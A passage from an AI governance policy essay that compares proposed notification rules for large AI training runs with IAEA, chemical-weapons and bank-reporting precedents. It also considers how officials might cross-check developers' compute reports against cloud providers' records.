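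The reporting dates used in other fields do not suit training runs. A 180-day notice period is twice as long as the illustrative run. Authorising a reactor is an official act with a date, but nobody authorises a training run, so only the company knows when it decided to start one. A new data center is more like a reactor, because it takes time to build and outsiders can see the construction. The 2024 American proposal would have covered planned clusters as well as planned runs, though only the very largest.

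Iran's dispute with the agency shows how a country can contest an early trigger. Iran had accepted the modified rule in 2003. On 24 March 2007 the UN Security Council adopted a new resolution against its nuclear programme, and five days later Iran told the agency that it had "suspended" the rule and would go back to the 1976 version. The Jerusalem Post article *Iran* reported that a government spokesman blamed the latest UN sanctions and said the suspension would last until the Security Council returned the case to the agency.

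According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007), Iran pointed out that its parliament had never ratified the modified rule. The agency replied that neither side could change the agreed arrangements alone and that Iran's safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending them.

The argument soon spread from reporting to inspection. Iran had already sent the agency design information for a reactor it was building at Arak, but it now refused a visit to check that information. It argued that a visit was not yet justified under the old rule because the reactor was far from receiving nuclear material. The agency answered that Code 3.1 governs when a country provides information, and that the right to verify it continues throughout a facility's life. In the meantime, the agency had to follow the construction on satellite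 images.

The dispute was still continuing 17 years later. *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024), from the American advocacy institute FDD, reports that the agency found Iran in breach of the modified rule after Iran began building another reactor without giving notice.

A developer could make similar arguments. The European Commission's claim that it is owed notice before training rests partly on guidelines that do not bind the courts, just as the claim to early notice of Iran's nuclear facilities rested on an arrangement that Iran's parliament had not ratified. A developer might also accept that it must report a plan but deny that officials may inspect an unfinished model. Legislators could prevent both arguments by putting the planning trigger in the law itself and stating that officials may check a report as soon as they receive it. Unreported training runs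 would still be harder to detect than Iran's facilities were, because a run in an existing data center requires no construction.

### Chemical plants: forecasts and results

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires each country to file two declarations a year for plants that handle more than a set amount of "Schedule 2" chemicals, which have legitimate industrial uses but could also help to make weapons. The first is due at least 60 days before the year begins and gives the quantities that each plant expects to produce, process or consume, and when. The second is due within 90 days of the year's end and gives the actual quantities. The same two declarations are required for plants that produce more than 30 tonnes of a "Schedule 3" chemical.

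Inspectors then check whether production matches the declarations. They can look at records and take samples, and they must give the country at least 48 hours' notice. A Schedule 2 plant can receive at most two routine inspections a year.

Officials could use paired forecasts and results for training runs with little change, but the annual calendar would not work. For the illustrative run, the forecast would be due by 2 November of the year before the run, probably before the developer had settled its plans. The result would not be due until 31 March of the year after the run, eight months after training ended.

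The convention's rule for late plans is more useful. If a country adds an activity after filing its forecast, it must declare the addition at least five days before the activity begins. The EU instead gives a developer two weeks from when it knows it will have to report. A developer that settled on the illustrative run on 30 April could report it to the Commission on 14 May, with training already under way. Under a five-day rule, it could not start until 5 May, even if it filed on 30 April. Leaving 50,000 rented chips idle costs about $2.2 million a day, so the developer would have a good reason to file early.

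The convention also has a version of the early-warning line. A plant must declare some of the most sensitive Schedule 2 chemicals above 1 kilogram, but becomes subject to routine inspection only above 10 kilograms. For the other Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is also ten times the declaration threshold. An AI equivalent would require a short notice at 10^25 operations and inspections or outside tests at 10^26. This would keep the burden on smaller developers low and give officials a list of companies that might soon cross the higher line.

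Sampling has no good equivalent for AI training. Inspectors can test a plant's equipment for chemicals that nobody declared, but a chip keeps no trace of the operations it performed last month. Officials would depend on logs, which someone has to keep and could alter.

### Banks: splitting a payment to avoid a report

American banks report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government after they happen. Splitting a payment to avoid the report is an offence, even if the money is legal. Similarly, anyone who receives more than $10,000 in cash through a trade or business has to file a form, whether the money arrives in one payment or in several related ones. Sastry and colleagues mention this rule as an example of how governments already track transactions.

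A reporting law for AI needs both parts of this approach: a rule that adds related amounts together and a separate offence of deliberate splitting. The rule would count two stages of training as one run whenever the second starts from weights that the first produced, which the 2024 American proposal left unclear. The offence would cover a developer that divided the work between subsidiaries or cloud companies to hide the total, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

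Proving the purpose would be difficult. A developer may rent from three providers because no single provider has enough chips, and may train in stages because that produces a better model. An internal message about keeping every invoice below the threshold would be good evidence, but few companies would write one. The offence should also not cover a developer that really does stop just below the threshold.

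Bank reporting of cash payments is a poor precedent for the timing of reports on training runs. Investigators can still use a record of a cash payment months later to trace where the money went, but when officials receive a report after training, the weights already exist. A bank also counts dollars, the same unit as the reporting limit, while a compute provider counts chip-hours and has to guess how many operations the customer performed in them.

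### Comparing developers' reports with providers' records

The developer submits all four reports in the combined scheme, so it could understate every figure by the same proportion and still look consistent. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss reporting by cloud providers as well as developers. They suggest that trustworthy reports, checked by outside auditors, could give a regulator some assurance that nobody was training an excessively risky model.

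Nuclear inspectors have long used a comparison of this kind. When one site ships material to another, both measure it, and the rules in the IAEA's guidance require procedures for reviewing any difference between the two measurements. For a training run, the provider measures what it supplied in chip-hours and the developer reports what it did with them in operations. Dividing the reported operations by the most that the chips could have performed gives the utilisation that the developer's figure implies. The illustrative customer's 105 million H100-hours could yield at most about 3.75 × 10^26 16-bit operations:

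| Total the developer reports | Implied utilisation | What officials might ask |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10^26 | 107% | Did it use 8-bit arithmetic, or other chips as well? |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 40% | Nothing, if the forecast was similar |
| 9.5 × 10^25 | 25% | Why was the run less efficient than planned? |
| 4.0 × 10^25 | 11% | What else were the chips doing? |

The third row is a problem because a developer that performed 1.5 × 10^26 operations could report 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold, and the implied utilisation would still be higher than the 21% that the Beam developers measured. Officials could not detect this underreporting from invoices alone. They would do better to compare the implied utilisation with that of the same developer's earlier runs on similar chips. Providers could also supply more direct measurements, such as instruction counts from the chips, though these cost more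 to collect and reveal more about the customer.

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that the provider check whether a developer's actual use of chips matches the use it declared, for example training several small models instead of one large one. The provider could also refuse to supply chips for a run above the threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government. The provider would report to officials only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, rather than passing them all its data.

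The paper also considers developers that move a run from one provider to another. If the illustrative run spent 22 days with each of four providers, each would see less than 4 × 10^25 operations, below even the early-warning line. The paper proposes that providers record how fast a customer computes as well as the total, because 50,000 chips working together look like a very large run from the first day. Providers could then share limited information about such customers with one another, in a form that protects confidential details. A rule based on speed would also cover companies that serve popular models, so officials would still need to ask what the chips were for.

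None of this works well if the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, because both gain from hiding a run. For such cases, *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, and in the longer term, rules that keep providers independent enough of their customers. Officials could also use an electricity supplier's meter readings as another outside record, although power use is not simply proportional to computation.

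A fair objection is that two companies now have to report on every run. The extra paperwork costs little compared with a nine-figure training bill, since the provider already counts chip-hours for its invoices. Officials bear the larger burden because they have to investigate mismatches, most of which are innocent. They could reduce this work by checking only a random sample of ordinary runs and every run whose implied utilisation is unusual for that developer.

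Confidentiality is the harder objection. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding both sets of reports would be an unusually attractive target for commercial and foreign spies. Regulatory staff who moved to a competitor or another country could take valuable knowledge with them. If the reports revealed how a company had improved its models, rivals might repeat the work sooner, and the reporting duty could speed up the developments it was meant to control.

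Whoever makes the comparison learns the developer's plans. If the provider does it, the government holds less data, but the provider has to know what its customer intends and may be a rival. If the regulator does it, the provider needs to know only about the booking, but one office holds the plans of every leading company and receives new figures throughout each run. The second arrangement seems better where providers also build models, as long as the notices contain only totals, dates and chip counts. The developer could still show its provider a receipt from the regulator before the chips start running. The receipt would reveal that a reportable run was coming, but not how large it would be.
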